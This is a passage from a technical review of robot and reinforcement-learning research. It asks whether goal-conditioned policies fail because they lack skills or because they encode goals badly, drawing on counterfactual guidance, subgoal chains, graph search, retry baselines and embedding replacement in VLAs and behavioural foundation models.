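All three models completed the trained task far more often than the requested one, so most of their failures point to a problem with goal encoding. Missing skill may also contribute, since π0.5 finished 93% of the runs in which it touched the trained object but only 43% of those in which it touched the requested one. These rates are approximate because a robot can touch both objects in one run, particularly in the long tasks.

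To check whether the trained object was drawing the robot away, Fang and colleagues removed that object from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same instructions. The grounding rate of π0.5 rose from 39.3% to 68.5%, and its success rate from 24.4% to 54.4%. The model had received no further training, so it must already have been able to do many of the tasks it had failed. The improvement does not show that the model understood the instructions any better, because the trained object was no longer there to draw the robot away. The robot still failed to touch the requested object in almost a third of the runs.

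### What guidance recovers

Fang and colleagues tried to strengthen the influence of the instruction while leaving the policy's weights frozen. Their method, counterfactual action guidance, computes one action with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the action without the instruction, a₁ is the action with it, and ω sets the strength of the guidance. Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary policy. Suppose the arm would move 4 cm left, towards the trained object, without an instruction, and 1 cm left with one. With ω = 1.5, the value used for π0.5, the arm moves −4 + 1.5 × 3 = 0.5 cm to the right.

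The action without the instruction can come from the same policy with its language input removed, or from a separate model trained without language. The separate model worked better for π0.5, raising the average grounding rate on LIBERO-CF from 30.8% to 46.3% and the success rate from 13.2% to 21.7%. Fang and colleagues note that guidance can't create a skill the policy lacks, so these gains suggest that the instruction was already influencing the actions in a useful direction, but too weakly.

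Guidance turned few of the competent wrong-target runs into successes. The robot completed the trained task 24.7 percentage points less often, but the requested task only 8.5 points more often. It may have lacked some of the skills it needed, or the guidance may have disturbed its movements, since Fang and colleagues found that too much guidance made manipulation less accurate. Because either could be the cause, a failure that persists under guidance is poor evidence of a missing skill.

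The real-robot results are more surprising. Without guidance, π0.5 went for the basket in all ten runs of "put the cup in the basket" but succeeded only twice, which looks like a missing skill. With guidance, it succeeded six times. In the same scene, success at putting the cup on a plate rose from two runs out of ten to seven. The robot had already been heading for the right place in most of these runs, so strengthening the instruction's influence seems to have helped it finish. Ten runs per instruction are few, but the pattern matches the wording experiments in INT-ACT, where changing the instruction's wording affected grasping as well as the choice of object.

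### When the instruction or the object is missing

An agent can reach the right object without using the instruction. When Fang and colleagues left the instruction blank on the original LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of them on average, and π0.5 completed 51.7%. An intention score therefore needs a blank-instruction baseline. If the agent reaches the requested object almost as often without the instruction as with it, reaching that object is not evidence that it understood the instruction.

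Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, went further by replacing or removing what the task depends on. In a task where the robot puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters. The robot still made almost the same movements and picked up the bottle. When they put a tin of alphabet soup in place of the bottle, it grasped the soup. When they left the spot empty, the arm still went there and closed its gripper on nothing.

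They present these as illustrations and give no rates, but they did measure success after moving the object. The success of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5's lasted until about 0.4. Even after a small shift, the arm tended to reach for the object's old position.

This behaviour complicates the scoring. A robot with spatial overfitting, or one that replays a memorised movement, gets a perfect intention score while the objects stay in their usual places, but seems to pick the wrong target, or none, once the objects move. Experimenters therefore have to shuffle the objects' positions between runs to find out what the robot is aiming at.

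Zhou and colleagues conclude that the instruction contributes little to the robot's decisions. The nonsense string is weak evidence for this, because it has no correct response and falling back on the usual task is reasonable. A valid instruction for a different object, as in LIBERO-CF or the target-replacement experiment of Jiang and colleagues, is a fairer test. Whether the conclusion holds also depends on the scene. In LIBERO-Goal, where the layout doesn't reveal the task, both OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 completed only about 10% of tasks with a blank instruction.

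### Tracing every start in a gridworld

Robot experiments sample only a few starting positions, but in a small gridworld researchers can check them all. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) trained agents on an open 8 × 8 grid, with a reward only for reaching the goal. After training, the agent always moves to the neighbouring cell that its value function rates highest. Training used every cell as a goal, so the failures are on goals the agent had a chance to practise.

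For a fixed goal g, the agent's next cell depends only on its current one, so the policy defines a map f_g from each cell s to a single successor f_g(s). Since the grid is finite, every path through this map eventually revisits a cell and then repeats the same loop. Dash calls such a loop an attractor, and the set of cells that lead into it the attractor's basin. The goal is an attractor of one cell because the agent stops there. Another attractor may be a cell where the agent keeps walking into the edge of the grid, or a group of cells that it keeps circling through.

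Local goal support measures whether the agent takes the final step when it is next to the goal:

LGS(g) = (number of neighbours s of g with f_g(s) = g) / (number of neighbours of g)

A cell that isn't on the edge has four neighbours. If the agent steps into the goal from three of them, the support is 0.75. If the support is zero, the agent can't reach the goal from anywhere else, because every path to it passes through a neighbour.

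Dash counted a goal as failed if the agent reached it within 16 steps from fewer than a quarter of the other cells. Over 20 training runs, the rule "support of at most 0.5" identified failed goals with a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.929. The stricter rule "support of zero" had perfect precision but a recall of only 0.171. When training favoured goals at the edge of the grid, the precision of the 0.5 rule was lower, at 0.834. Applying this rule takes at most four one-step checks per goal, whereas a full evaluation takes 63 rollouts.

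High support does not guarantee success, because the agent may never get near the goal. In a corridor of ten cells with the goal at cell 9, an agent might step into the goal from both cell 8 and cell 10, which makes the support 1, but move back and forth between cells 4 and 5. If it also moves toward this loop from cells 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, it reaches the goal from only two of the nine possible starts. In Dash's main experiment, 34 interior goals had full support but a success rate below 0.75, with an average of 0.587. For these goals, the largest rival basin covered about a third of the grid on average.

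The agent can make all four moves in any cell, so weak support is not evidence of a missing motor skill. To help locate the fault for a failed goal g, an experimenter could follow the maps for the other 63 goals and count the starts from which each path passes through g. If the agent reaches g more reliably while pursuing some other goal, there is an encoding gap, which the experimenter can measure exactly on a grid this small. In the corridor, the fault lies far from the goal. The agent would succeed from every start if something led it past the loop to cell 8.

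## Giving the agent subgoals on the way to the failed goal

An agent may fail to reach a distant goal even though it can complete each part of the route. To test for this, an experimenter freezes the policy and chooses a series of subgoals that the agent can reach one at a time. They present the first subgoal, switch to the next when the agent gets close, and finish with the failed goal. They then compare the success rate with the same policy's rate when given only the final goal, using the same starting states and total time limit.

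If the chain succeeds, the agent can perform each leg from the state where the previous leg ended. Testing each leg from a clean start would not show this, because a robot that can close a drawer from its rest position may fail with a cup in its gripper. The gain from the chain is a lower bound on the sum of the encoding and sequencing gaps, as long as the subgoals are among the permitted embeddings.

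Subgoals can be positions, images or sentences, and an experimenter can switch a robot policy such as π0 from one familiar instruction to another mid-task. But someone who picks subgoals by hand may choose them badly, or adjust them until the agent reaches the final goal. In navigation, an algorithm can choose the subgoals instead.

### Search on the Replay Buffer

*Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) describes an early method of this kind. The agent receives a reward of −1 per step with no discounting, so its value function, with the sign reversed, estimates the number of steps to a goal. The algorithm treats the agent's stored observations as points in a graph and connects two points if the estimated distance between them is below a cut-off. It then uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest path to the goal in this graph, and the points along that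 path become the subgoals.

If the value function wrongly estimates that two distant states are close together, the shortest path the search finds will probably include that false link. Eysenbach and colleagues call these errors wormholes, and they combined the estimates of several value networks to make them rarer.

The experiments used simulated houses, where the agent saw panoramic images and 80% of its training goals lay within four steps. Without graph search, the policy's success rate fell quickly as the distance to the goal increased. With it, the same policy still reached about 90% of goals up to 20 steps away. In 22 houses absent from training, the policy reached almost 80% of goals ten steps away with search and less than 20% without it. At 20 steps, it reached 40% with search and nearly zero without. However, the algorithm needed 1,000 observations from each new house to build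 its graph.

### Test-Time Graph Search

Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, applied graph search to frozen policies from five existing learning methods. These methods learn offline, from a fixed dataset of recorded movements. The algorithm samples 4,000 states from this dataset and estimates the number of steps from each state to every other. For a value function V with a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor γ, the estimate is

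d(s, g) = log_γ(1 + (1 − γ)V(s, g))

This formula inverts the discounted sum of −1 rewards, and it magnifies value errors at long range. With γ = 0.98, a 1% error in the value changes the estimate for a true distance of 200 steps to about 178 or 240, depending on the sign of the error, but shifts an estimate of ten steps by only about 0.1 steps.

The algorithm therefore gives long edges very large weights. An edge shorter than a threshold τ has a weight equal to its estimated length d, and a longer one has a weight of d × 1000^(d/τ). With τ = 12, ten edges of ten steps have a total weight of 100, while one edge of 18 steps has a weight of about 569,000. Dijkstra's algorithm will use the long edge only if no chain of short ones leads to the goal. It computes one path per episode, from the sampled state nearest the start to the one nearest the goal.

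At every step, the algorithm then chooses what to show the policy:

- If the final goal is within an estimated T steps, it presents the final goal.
- Otherwise, it presents the farthest waypoint ahead that is within T steps.
- If no waypoint ahead is that close, it presents the next one on the path.

The algorithm also records how far along the path the agent has come and never moves this marker backwards. In most runs T was 24 or 48 steps, twice the threshold τ. This rule responds to the agent's state, but the policy must still produce all the joint movements needed to reach a subgoal 24 steps away.

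### Results on OGBench

Opryshko and colleagues used OGBench, a benchmark for offline goal-reaching. In its maze tasks, the agent is a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid. The "navigate" datasets record a noisy expert travelling to random goals. The "stitch" datasets contain only short trajectories, so the agent must combine parts of several trajectories to reach a distant goal. The table gives success rates in the largest mazes for policies trained with HIQL, averaged over eight training seeds.

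| Dataset | HIQL alone | HIQL with graph search |
|---|---|---|
| pointmaze-giant-navigate | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| pointmaze-giant-stitch | 0.0% | 80.9% |
| antmaze-giant-navigate | 65.0% | 65.8% |
| antmaze-giant-stitch | 1.4% | 78.6% |
| humanoidmaze-giant-navigate | 16.0% | 85.3% |
| humanoidmaze-giant-stitch | 4.4% | 78.1% |

Missing skills cannot explain most of the failures on antmaze-giant-stitch, because the same frozen weights succeed 78.6% of the time when given subgoals. The ant trained on short trajectories had learned the parts of the route but could not combine them when given only the final goal. The ant trained on the navigate data, which contains longer trajectories, gained almost nothing from subgoals. This suggests that a policy learns from long examples how to reach the goal without subgoals.

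The humanoid results count against such a simple rule, because the humanoid also had the navigate data but succeeded only 16.0% of the time until it received subgoals.

The two ant experiments also used different subgoal spacing. The threshold τ was 12 steps for the stitch data and 24 for the navigate data, with T twice as large. When Opryshko and colleagues used the wider spacing on the stitch data, success was only 19.0% in one set of runs and 48% in another. Closer subgoals might therefore have helped the navigate-trained ant too.

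HIQL already has a high-level policy that proposes subgoals to a low-level one, so its large gains from the supplied subgoals suggest that its own were poor. But supplied subgoals also raised the success of GCIQL, which has no such hierarchy, from 0.0% to 32.7% on antmaze-giant-stitch.

### Planning invariance

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the conditions under which subgoals should make no difference. They call a policy planning-invariant if it acts the same way for a distant goal g as for the waypoint w that a planner would choose on the way there:

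π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w), where w = PLAN(s, g)

If this holds in every state, the agent moves the same way whether it receives the planner's waypoints or only the final goal, so the waypoints cannot change its success rate.

Myers and colleagues prove that such policies exist. They start from a distance d that may differ between the outward and return journeys but satisfies the triangle inequality:

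d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

The planner picks a waypoint w that minimises d(s, w) + d(w, g). Such a waypoint lies on a shortest route, so this sum equals d(s, g), the shortest distance to the goal. The policy picks the action a that minimises d(s, a, g), the distance to the goal if the agent takes action a first. If a is the best action for reaching w, the shortest route that starts with a and passes through w has length d(s, g), so a is also a best action for reaching g. If several actions are equally good, the policy must break the tie in the same way for w and g.

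A policy of this kind can extend short-range skill to any distance. Suppose it acts optimally from every state for all goals less than 10 steps away. A shortest route to any goal less than 20 steps away has a waypoint less than 10 steps from the agent. The policy acts optimally for that waypoint and, because of planning invariance, takes the same action for the goal. Its range is therefore 20 steps, and the same argument extends it to 40, 80 and beyond. Myers and colleagues call this horizon generalisation. The proof requires the policy to be reliable at short range everywhere, so it doesn't cover parts of the environment that the agent has never learned to cross.

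They tested the theory in a small maze, using 3,000 random walks of 50 steps. Only 14% of start–goal pairs occurred together in any walk. One policy followed the travel times estimated from these walks. A second policy followed corrected estimates. The correction repeatedly replaced d(s, g), the estimated travel time from s to g, with the shortest total through any waypoint, until the estimates satisfied the triangle inequality. The second policy was nearly as successful on distant goals as on near ones, and it gained less than the first from a planner's waypoints.

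Neural networks showed a similar pattern. A method called CMD-1, whose architecture enforces the triangle inequality, kept about 80% of its success each time the distance to the goal doubled. Networks that measured the straight-line distance between learned features kept about 50%. After three doublings, these rates would leave 51% and 12.5% of the original success. Across the methods tested, those that gained least from waypoints generally lost the least success as distance grew. In a harder test, with a simulated ant trained on goals at most 10 metres away, no method generalised perfectly to longer distances.

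The exception was a policy that moved at random. It was perfectly planning-invariant because it ignored its goal, but it performed poorly even on nearby goals. If subgoals bring no gain, the policy may not need them, or it may be unable to get from one subgoal to the next. Opryshko and colleagues found an example of this inability on humanoidmaze-giant-stitch, where GCIQL succeeded 0.2% of the time with or without subgoals. They attribute this to the policy being unreliable even at short range.

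### Separating the plan, the distance and the unfamiliar goal

If the agent reaches the failed goal through a chain of subgoals, it is still unclear why the final goal alone was not enough. The subgoals give the agent a route, bring its current goal closer, and may replace an unfamiliar goal with familiar ones. Any of these could explain the success, but only the last directly concerns how the agent encodes unseen goals.

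The subgoals' familiarity probably explains little of the gain in either navigation study. In Eysenbach and colleagues' study, the subgoals were images from the same unfamiliar house as the final goal, yet the policy could reach them when they were close. In HIQL, 30% of the training goals were states drawn at random from the whole dataset, so the final goals were probably similar to ones the agent had practised. These studies are therefore better evidence about distant goals than about unfamiliar ones.

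For a goal that is both distant and unfamiliar, an experimenter can vary one factor at a time:

| Control | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Present unfamiliar goals a few steps away | The agent encodes these goals badly, if it can reach familiar goals in the same places |
| Present a familiar goal as far away as the failed one | The distance or the route causes trouble even without novelty |
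| Present a familiar goal equally far away along a straight, open path | Distance causes trouble even when the agent needs no detour |
| Start the agent at the last subgoal and present the failed goal | The agent encodes the failed goal badly or cannot perform the last leg |

Suppose a delivery robot has never been given the archive as a goal. From 60 metres away, it reaches the archive in 10% of rollouts without subgoals and 80% with subgoals along the corridors. From 5 metres away, it reaches the archive in 85% of rollouts without subgoals. It reaches a familiar office 60 metres away in 12%. The new goal is not the main problem, because the robot does almost as badly with a familiar goal at the same distance. If it had reached the distant office in 80% of rollouts, the failure would be specific to the archive as a distant goal, and the archive's encoding would be a more likely cause.

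The last leg needs its own test because the chain ends with the failed goal itself. If the robot encodes "archive" as "kitchen", it will follow the subgoals to the archive door and then leave for the kitchen, because subgoals can't repair an encoding that is wrong at every distance. A successful chain is therefore evidence that the final goal's embedding works at short range, but only if the last subgoal lies outside the goal's success tolerance. Otherwise, the robot can succeed without using that embedding.

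It also helps to run the last leg both from a clean reset at the last subgoal and from the state in which the agent actually arrives there. If the agent succeeds only after the reset, it can perform the movement but not from the position, speed or grip that the previous leg leaves it with.

### Why a failed chain is ambiguous

A chain may fail because the agent can't perform one of the legs or because the subgoals are badly chosen. Opryshko and colleagues changed the two distance settings on antmaze-giant-stitch, and the success rate of the same HIQL policies ranged from 1.1% to 78.6%. Someone who tried only the widest spacing would have found no gain over the 1.4% baseline and might have concluded that the ant lacked the skills.

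The graph can cause the failure. When Opryshko and colleagues deleted every edge longer than τ instead of penalising it, success on this dataset fell from 78.6% to 2.2%, because in 99% of episodes no path connected the start to the goal. Inaccurate distances can also cause failures. Eysenbach and colleagues compared their method with Semi-Parametric Topological Memory, an earlier, less successful method that also searches a graph for waypoints. Without search, the earlier method's policy was better than theirs. When they used that policy in their own graph search, the success rate did not change, so they concluded that the earlier method did worse because of its distance estimates.

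Sometimes the dataset contains no useful subgoals. On four of OGBench's robot-manipulation tasks, graph search raised GCIQL's success by at most two percentage points. Opryshko and colleagues found that, according to the value function, few or no states in the data lay between the start and the goal. To check for this without rollouts, they propose dividing the longest estimated hop on the planned path by the estimated distance from start to goal. This ratio was 0.04 to 0.22 in the mazes and 0.46 to 0.62 in manipulation. A high ratio means that the agent still has to cover much of the distance in one hop, so the test has supplied almost no subgoals.

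Subgoals can also make an agent worse. On antmaze-medium-stitch, Opryshko and colleagues' method cut the success rate of QRL, another of the five learning methods, from 62.0% to 40.1%, although they say the method falls back on the original policy when it cannot help.

Small errors can add up even when the subgoals are good. If each leg succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 20 legs succeeds only 36% of the time. The experimenter should record where each chain fails. If the failures are spread evenly, the agent is probably a little unreliable everywhere. If they cluster at one leg, the agent may lack a skill which that leg requires, and the experimenter can repeat the leg with different subgoals, starting from the state in which the agent reached it.

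The agent may also not understand verbal subgoals. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five publicly available VLAs on short pick-and-place tasks with a simulated arm. Every eight steps, a separate vision-language model watched the robot and added to the original instruction a sentence describing the robot's next movement. Average success fell from 69.4% to 56.5% for the three general-purpose models, and from 62.8% to 45.8% for the two models designed to follow instructions more closely.

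Park and colleagues then trained versions of the models on the same kind of demonstrations, with a sentence describing the robot's movement in each segment. Adding such sentences lowered these versions' success by only 2.0 points on average, compared with 13.1 points for versions trained with the original instructions alone. Much of the harm therefore seems to have occurred because the models had not learned to use sentences of this kind. A robot given a chain of unfamiliar sentences could fail even if it could perform every movement they described.

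### The retry baseline

Some failures disappear when the agent tries again. Park and colleagues measured how often this happens by collecting 684 failed episodes from the five public models. For each episode, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro received a video and a record of the robot's movements, and wrote a one- or two-sentence correction, such as an instruction to move the gripper further right before closing it. The researchers checked 50 corrections by hand, including some for the retrained models, and judged that 44 identified the cause of the failure and that the robot could carry out all 50.

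They then reran each failed episode from the same initial state under several conditions. In the plain retry, they kept the instruction and changed only the random seed, which controls the randomness in the policy's actions.

| Condition | Failed episodes that succeeded when rerun |
|---|---|
| Plain retry with a new random seed | 20.9% |
| Correction | 10.2% |
| Correction with its advice reversed | 8.2% |
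| Neutral sentence asking the robot to follow the instruction | 19.7% |

The corrections rescued about half as many episodes as plain retries. The difference was statistically significant for each of the three general-purpose models but not for the other two. Keeping the original seed might have put the corrections at a disadvantage, but they still rescued only 10.8% with the retry's seed. The result for the neutral sentence suggests that adding text did not in itself cause the lower rate. All these tests used one type of robot in one simulator, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

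A successful retry shows that the robot could sometimes do the task under the original instruction, so the earlier failure is weak evidence for either a missing skill or a bad goal encoding. Without the retries, the corrections would have seemed to fix one failure in ten, and an experimenter could have taken this as evidence that the robot had the skill and needed only a better instruction.

The same problem arises whenever someone selects failed episodes and tries to rescue them, whether with subgoals, a new embedding or advice. For π0, plain retries succeeded in 36.1% of the failed episodes, so a chain of subgoals that rescued 30% would be worse than retrying without them. Opryshko and colleagues avoid this bias by comparing success with and without subgoals over all rollouts, instead of selecting the failures first. On antmaze-giant-stitch, success rose from 1.4% without subgoals to 78.6%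 with them, and retries could explain very little of that rise because the baseline was so low.

An experimenter who reruns selected failures with subgoals should therefore also rerun them without subgoals, from the same starting states and with the same time limit. If the policy has no randomness, an exact repeat will only reproduce the failure, so the experimenter should vary the starting state slightly and use the same variations with and without subgoals. McNemar's test, which Park and colleagues used, then compares the two outcomes for each episode and counts only the episodes in which they differ. Suppose that, out of 100 failures, 20 succeed only with subgoals and 8 only without them. If subgoals made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.6% of the time.

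## Replacing the goal embedding in a frozen policy

Subgoals still pass through the agent's goal encoder, so a more direct test is to bypass it. The experimenter freezes the policy, lets it attempt the failed goal again, and gives the action module a different embedding from the one the encoder produced. If the policy now succeeds, it already had the behaviour, and the encoder's embedding did not trigger it. If the replacement embedding stays fixed for the whole rollout, the rise in the success rate is a lower bound on the encoding gap. If the embedding changes during the rollout, the rise is a lower bound on the sum of the encoding and sequencing gaps, as with subgoals.

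The replacement can come from several places:

- A goal the agent already knows. A robot that fails at "pick up the juice" might succeed with the embedding for "pick up the milk".
- A blend of two known embeddings, which may shift from one to the other during the rollout.
- A search, which tries many vectors and keeps the one that scores best.
- Another rollout, from which the experimenter records the network's activations and copies them in step by step.

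The last two give the agent the most help. A search may find a vector that no goal would produce. Activations copied at every step may encode the movement itself, in which case the experimenter is directly controlling what the agent does.

### Blending the codes of two tasks

In each of the 20 recombined tasks in Li's libero-ood benchmark, the robot must pick up an object at one place seen in training and put it down at another, so only the path between them is new. Ten tasks, such as putting the wine bottle on the stove, use the scene of the LIBERO-Goal training suite. In the other ten, the robot moves a bowl to the stove or the cabinet, or puts a grocery item such as milk on a plate.

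To get a code for a training task, Li ran π0 on the observations from 20 demonstrations of it and recorded the hidden states at the instruction's tokens. The average over all steps of all the demonstrations is the task's text latent:

T = (1/N) Σₖ Σᵢ hₖ(i)

Here hₖ(i) is the stack of hidden states at step i of demonstration k, and N is the total number of steps. The average discards the order of events, so a text latent does not record a movement step by step.

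Li first checked that text latents work on familiar tasks. With a blank instruction, π0 completed 16% to 28% of the tasks in three training suites. Adding each task's text latent to the hidden states, with the instruction still blank, raised success to between 81% and 94%, compared with 95% to 98% for the real instructions.

For a new task, Li kept the new instruction and added a changing mixture of two text latents. T₁ comes from a training task with the right pick-up place and T₂ from one with the right destination:

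h′(i) = h(i) + [(1 − α)T₁ + αT₂] − [(1 − α)T₂ + αT₁], where α = i/λ

The schedule length λ is the average number of steps in a LIBERO task, and α stops rising when it reaches 1. The added term simplifies to (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂), so it starts by adding the first task's code and subtracting the second's, falls to zero halfway through, and ends with the signs reversed. For "put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet", the term first pushes the robot towards a cream-cheese task and away from a cabinet task, then does the opposite.

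Li also tried prompt switching, a simpler method that gives the robot the first training task's instruction, then switches to the second task's after λ/2 steps.

| What π0 received | LIBERO-Goal scene | Other ten tasks | All 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new instruction alone | 2% | 16% | 9% |
| One training instruction, then another | 72% | 66% | 69% |
| The new instruction and blended text latents | 85% | 81% | 83% |
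| A blank instruction and blended text latents | 33% | 18% | 25% |

Prompt switching is the cleaner evidence, even though its success rate is lower. It uses only instructions from training and changes them once, at a preset time, so it gives the robot very little information about how to move. The rise in success from 9% to 69% is hard to explain unless π0 could already perform most of these movements.

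The last row of the table helps locate the fault. A text latent can replace the instruction for a familiar task, but a blend works poorly without the new instruction. π0's own encoding of the new instruction must therefore have contributed something useful, so it is incomplete rather than entirely wrong.

One task failed in all ten runs with blended latents. The robot was told to take the bowl next to the plate and put it on the stove, but it kept putting the bowl on the plate, as it had in training. With the same method, it put a bowl from the centre of the table on the stove in all ten runs, and a bowl from a cookie box on the stove in eight. Li suspects that the blend's first latent was too strong or its second too weak. If so, a badly balanced blend can make an available skill look missing.

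Prompt switching did far less for the other models. It raised π0-fast, a relative of π0 that generates its actions differently, from 15% to 35%. OpenVLA-OFT went from 1% to 0%, and UniVLA from 21% to 2%. UniVLA must have had at least some of the skills, because it used them in a fifth of its runs without the switch. Prompt switching can therefore fail on a model that has some of the skills, so its failure on OpenVLA-OFT doesn't prove that OpenVLA-OFT lacked them. The success with π0 doesn't prove that the other models had them, either. Li allows that these models may be unable to recombine what they learned, or may never have formed reusable codes for the skills.

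### Which skill did π0 have?

The rescue of π0 depended on where the objects stood. In four of the tasks in the LIBERO-Goal scene, Li put an unfamiliar object where a familiar one had stood in training. For "put the orange juice on the stove", the juice took the wine bottle's place, and the bottle stood elsewhere within reach. Li then replaced both the instruction and the hidden states with codes for moving the wine bottle. The robot went to the bottle's old place and picked up the juice instead. Across the four tasks, this method succeeded in 85% of runs.

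These runs count as successes by the usual criterion, but they also show the spatial overfitting described earlier. The overfitting affected destinations too. When a basket stood where the stove had been, the code for putting an object on the stove made the robot put it in the basket. Li used two further tests to check for spatial overfitting in other models.

Both tests used LIBERO-Object, a training suite in which the robot puts one of ten groceries in a basket. The requested item stands at the centre of the scene in five tasks and in the top-right corner in the other five. Li first replaced the ten instructions with two, "pick up the cream cheese" for every item at the centre and "pick up the alphabet soup" for every item in the corner. The four models still picked up the item in the expected place in 86% to 99% of runs, although real cream cheese and soup stood elsewhere in the scene.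 Li then restored the correct instructions and moved the requested item to a third place. All four models scored 0%. The arm went to the item's old position, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket.

These results limit the claim that π0 had the skill for the failed goals. It could move to a trained pick-up place, close the gripper, and carry the object along a new path to a trained destination. That is enough to put the juice on the stove in that layout, so the original failure at that goal was an encoding failure. But Li's experiments don't show that any embedding would work if the goal were to put the juice on the stove from any starting position. The training tasks in LIBERO-Object had only two pick-up places, so their embeddings probably can't direct the arm to a third.

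An experimenter should therefore set the range of object positions before concluding that the agent has a skill. Otherwise, they may mistake a learned route for a general ability.

### Searching for a better embedding

To blend embeddings, the experimenter must know which two tasks to combine. Searching for an embedding requires less knowledge, but the embedding must be small enough to search and the experimenter must be able to score each attempt. Behavioural foundation models, which learn a large family of behaviours before anyone gives them a task, can have embeddings that small. A vector z selects one policy π_z from the family, and in several published models z has only 50 or 100 components.

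Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, asked whether such families contain better policies for a new task than the one the model selects for itself. The task here is a reward function r(s), which gives each state a score. The model has learned a set of features φ(s) that describe states, and it chooses the vector z that makes φ(s)ᵀz match the reward as closely as possible over a set of stored states:

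z_r = argmin E[(r(s) − φ(s)ᵀz)²] = E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ]⁻¹ E[φ(s)r(s)]

This is ordinary linear regression acting as the goal encoder, and it can fail even when the calculation is exact. Suppose a square room has its origin at the centre, the stored states cover it evenly, and the two features are a state's east–west and north–south coordinates. A new task rewards the agent for standing near the centre. States equally far east and west of the centre earn the same reward, as do those equally far north and south, so the reward has no linear relationship with either coordinate. The regression returns z = 0, which contains no information about the task, even if some policy in the family would take the agent to the centre and keep it there.

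Sikchi and colleagues propose two ways to search for a better z. Both start from z_r and leave the policy network frozen.

Residual Latent Adaptation (ReLA) learns how good each action is for the new task and uses this to adjust z. The pretrained model already includes successor features, ψ, which predict the discounted sum of features the agent will encounter. Their product with z_r predicts the part of the future reward that the features can express. ReLA trains a small additional network to predict the rest, while the pretrained model, including ψ, stays frozen.

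Lookahead Latent Adaptation (LoLA) keeps all the pretrained networks frozen and adds no new ones. It draws several vectors from a normal distribution centred on the current z, runs each from the same starting state for a fixed number of steps, and moves the centre towards the vectors that scored better. Each score is the reward collected during those steps plus an estimate of later reward from the frozen successor features. However, LoLA has to be able to return the environment to any state the agent has visited, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible on a real robot.

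The experiments covered 64 tasks and four kinds of behavioural foundation model. Nineteen tasks used simple simulated bodies, such as a point mass and a two-legged walker, and 45 used a simulated humanoid. Searching improved the average return by about 10% to 30% on the simple bodies and 40% to 50% on the humanoid. After only 20 episodes, LoLA had gained about 10% on the simple bodies and 40% on the humanoid. These percentages are relative gains in return, not the share of failed tasks that began to succeed. A 40% gain would take an agent from a return of 500 to 700.

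Each policy in the search keeps one z for a whole rollout, so the gains cannot come from sequencing different z's and are evidence of an encoding gap. The frozen network could already produce the better behaviour, but the regression had produced the wrong z.

Sikchi and colleagues then looked for the reason, using three of the models. They searched from a random starting vector using either the task's true reward or the reconstructed reward φ(s)ᵀz_r, which contains only the information the regression retained. Searching on stored data with the reconstructed reward gave better policies than z_r did, so the pretrained policy for z_r was not the best in the family even for the reward it was supposed to maximise. Searching with the true reward gave consistently better results still, so the regression had also lost useful information about the task.

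On the simple bodies, ReLA and LoLA reached similar returns with different vectors, so one task may have many good embeddings. The distance between z_r and a vector found by search is therefore a poor measure of how wrong z_r was.

### Inferring the task from new experience

A badly chosen vector may also result from poor data. The regression needs stored states with reward labels, and those states may rarely include the ones that matter for the new task. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, have the agent collect its own data during the task. Their method, OpTI-BFM, keeps the pretrained features, successor features and policies fixed and updates only its estimate of z. After each step, it adds the new state and reward to a regression:

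ẑ = (λI + Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ)⁻¹ Σ φ(sᵢ)rᵢ

The small constant λ (unrelated to Li's schedule length) keeps the calculation stable when there is little data. The method tracks a region around ẑ that probably contains the true task vector, and chooses the z with the highest predicted return under the most favourable task vector in that region. This optimism makes the agent try behaviours that might be good, and the rewards it receives shrink the region.

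For a version that updates z only between episodes, Rupf and colleagues prove that the average return lost per episode over n episodes is at most proportional to d/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of components in z. The proof assumes perfect pretraining and a reward that the features can express, apart from random noise. In simulated control tasks, the method identified the task within a handful of episodes and eventually matched or beat the standard regression, which used far more labelled data.

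Using both kinds of search helps diagnose the failure. OpTI-BFM still assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. If it recovers good behaviour, poor data probably caused the problem with the original vector. If it doesn't, but LoLA or ReLA does, the features or the pairing of vectors with policies is a more likely cause. An experimenter should hold the final vector z fixed when measuring the result, because the main version of OpTI-BFM may change z at every step.

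### Copying activations from another rollout

VLAs have no such compact task vector, so some experimenters copy activations from a successful rollout instead. Grant, Zhao and Wang tested this on five VLAs in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026). They recorded the activations of chosen layers at every step of a source rollout. They then overwrote the same layers' activations with the recording during a second rollout, the destination, while the rest of the network ran as usual.

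In the null condition, the source had the correct instruction and the destination had a blank one. The table gives π0.5's success rates in three LIBERO suites, each based on 50 rollouts. The recording came from PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0.5.

| What π0.5 received | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | 90% | 92% | 88% |
| Blank instruction | 6% | 22% | 62% |
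| Blank instruction and recorded activations | 80% | 70% | 78% |

The recorded activations restored most of the lost performance in the first two suites. In LIBERO-Spatial, the difference between 62% and 78% could be due to chance.

The same method harmed OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert. The model completed 96% of the LIBERO-Object tasks with a blank instruction, but only 14.6% when it also received recorded activations. It had the skill, so copying the activations must have disrupted it. Someone who saw only the second result might have concluded that the skill was missing.

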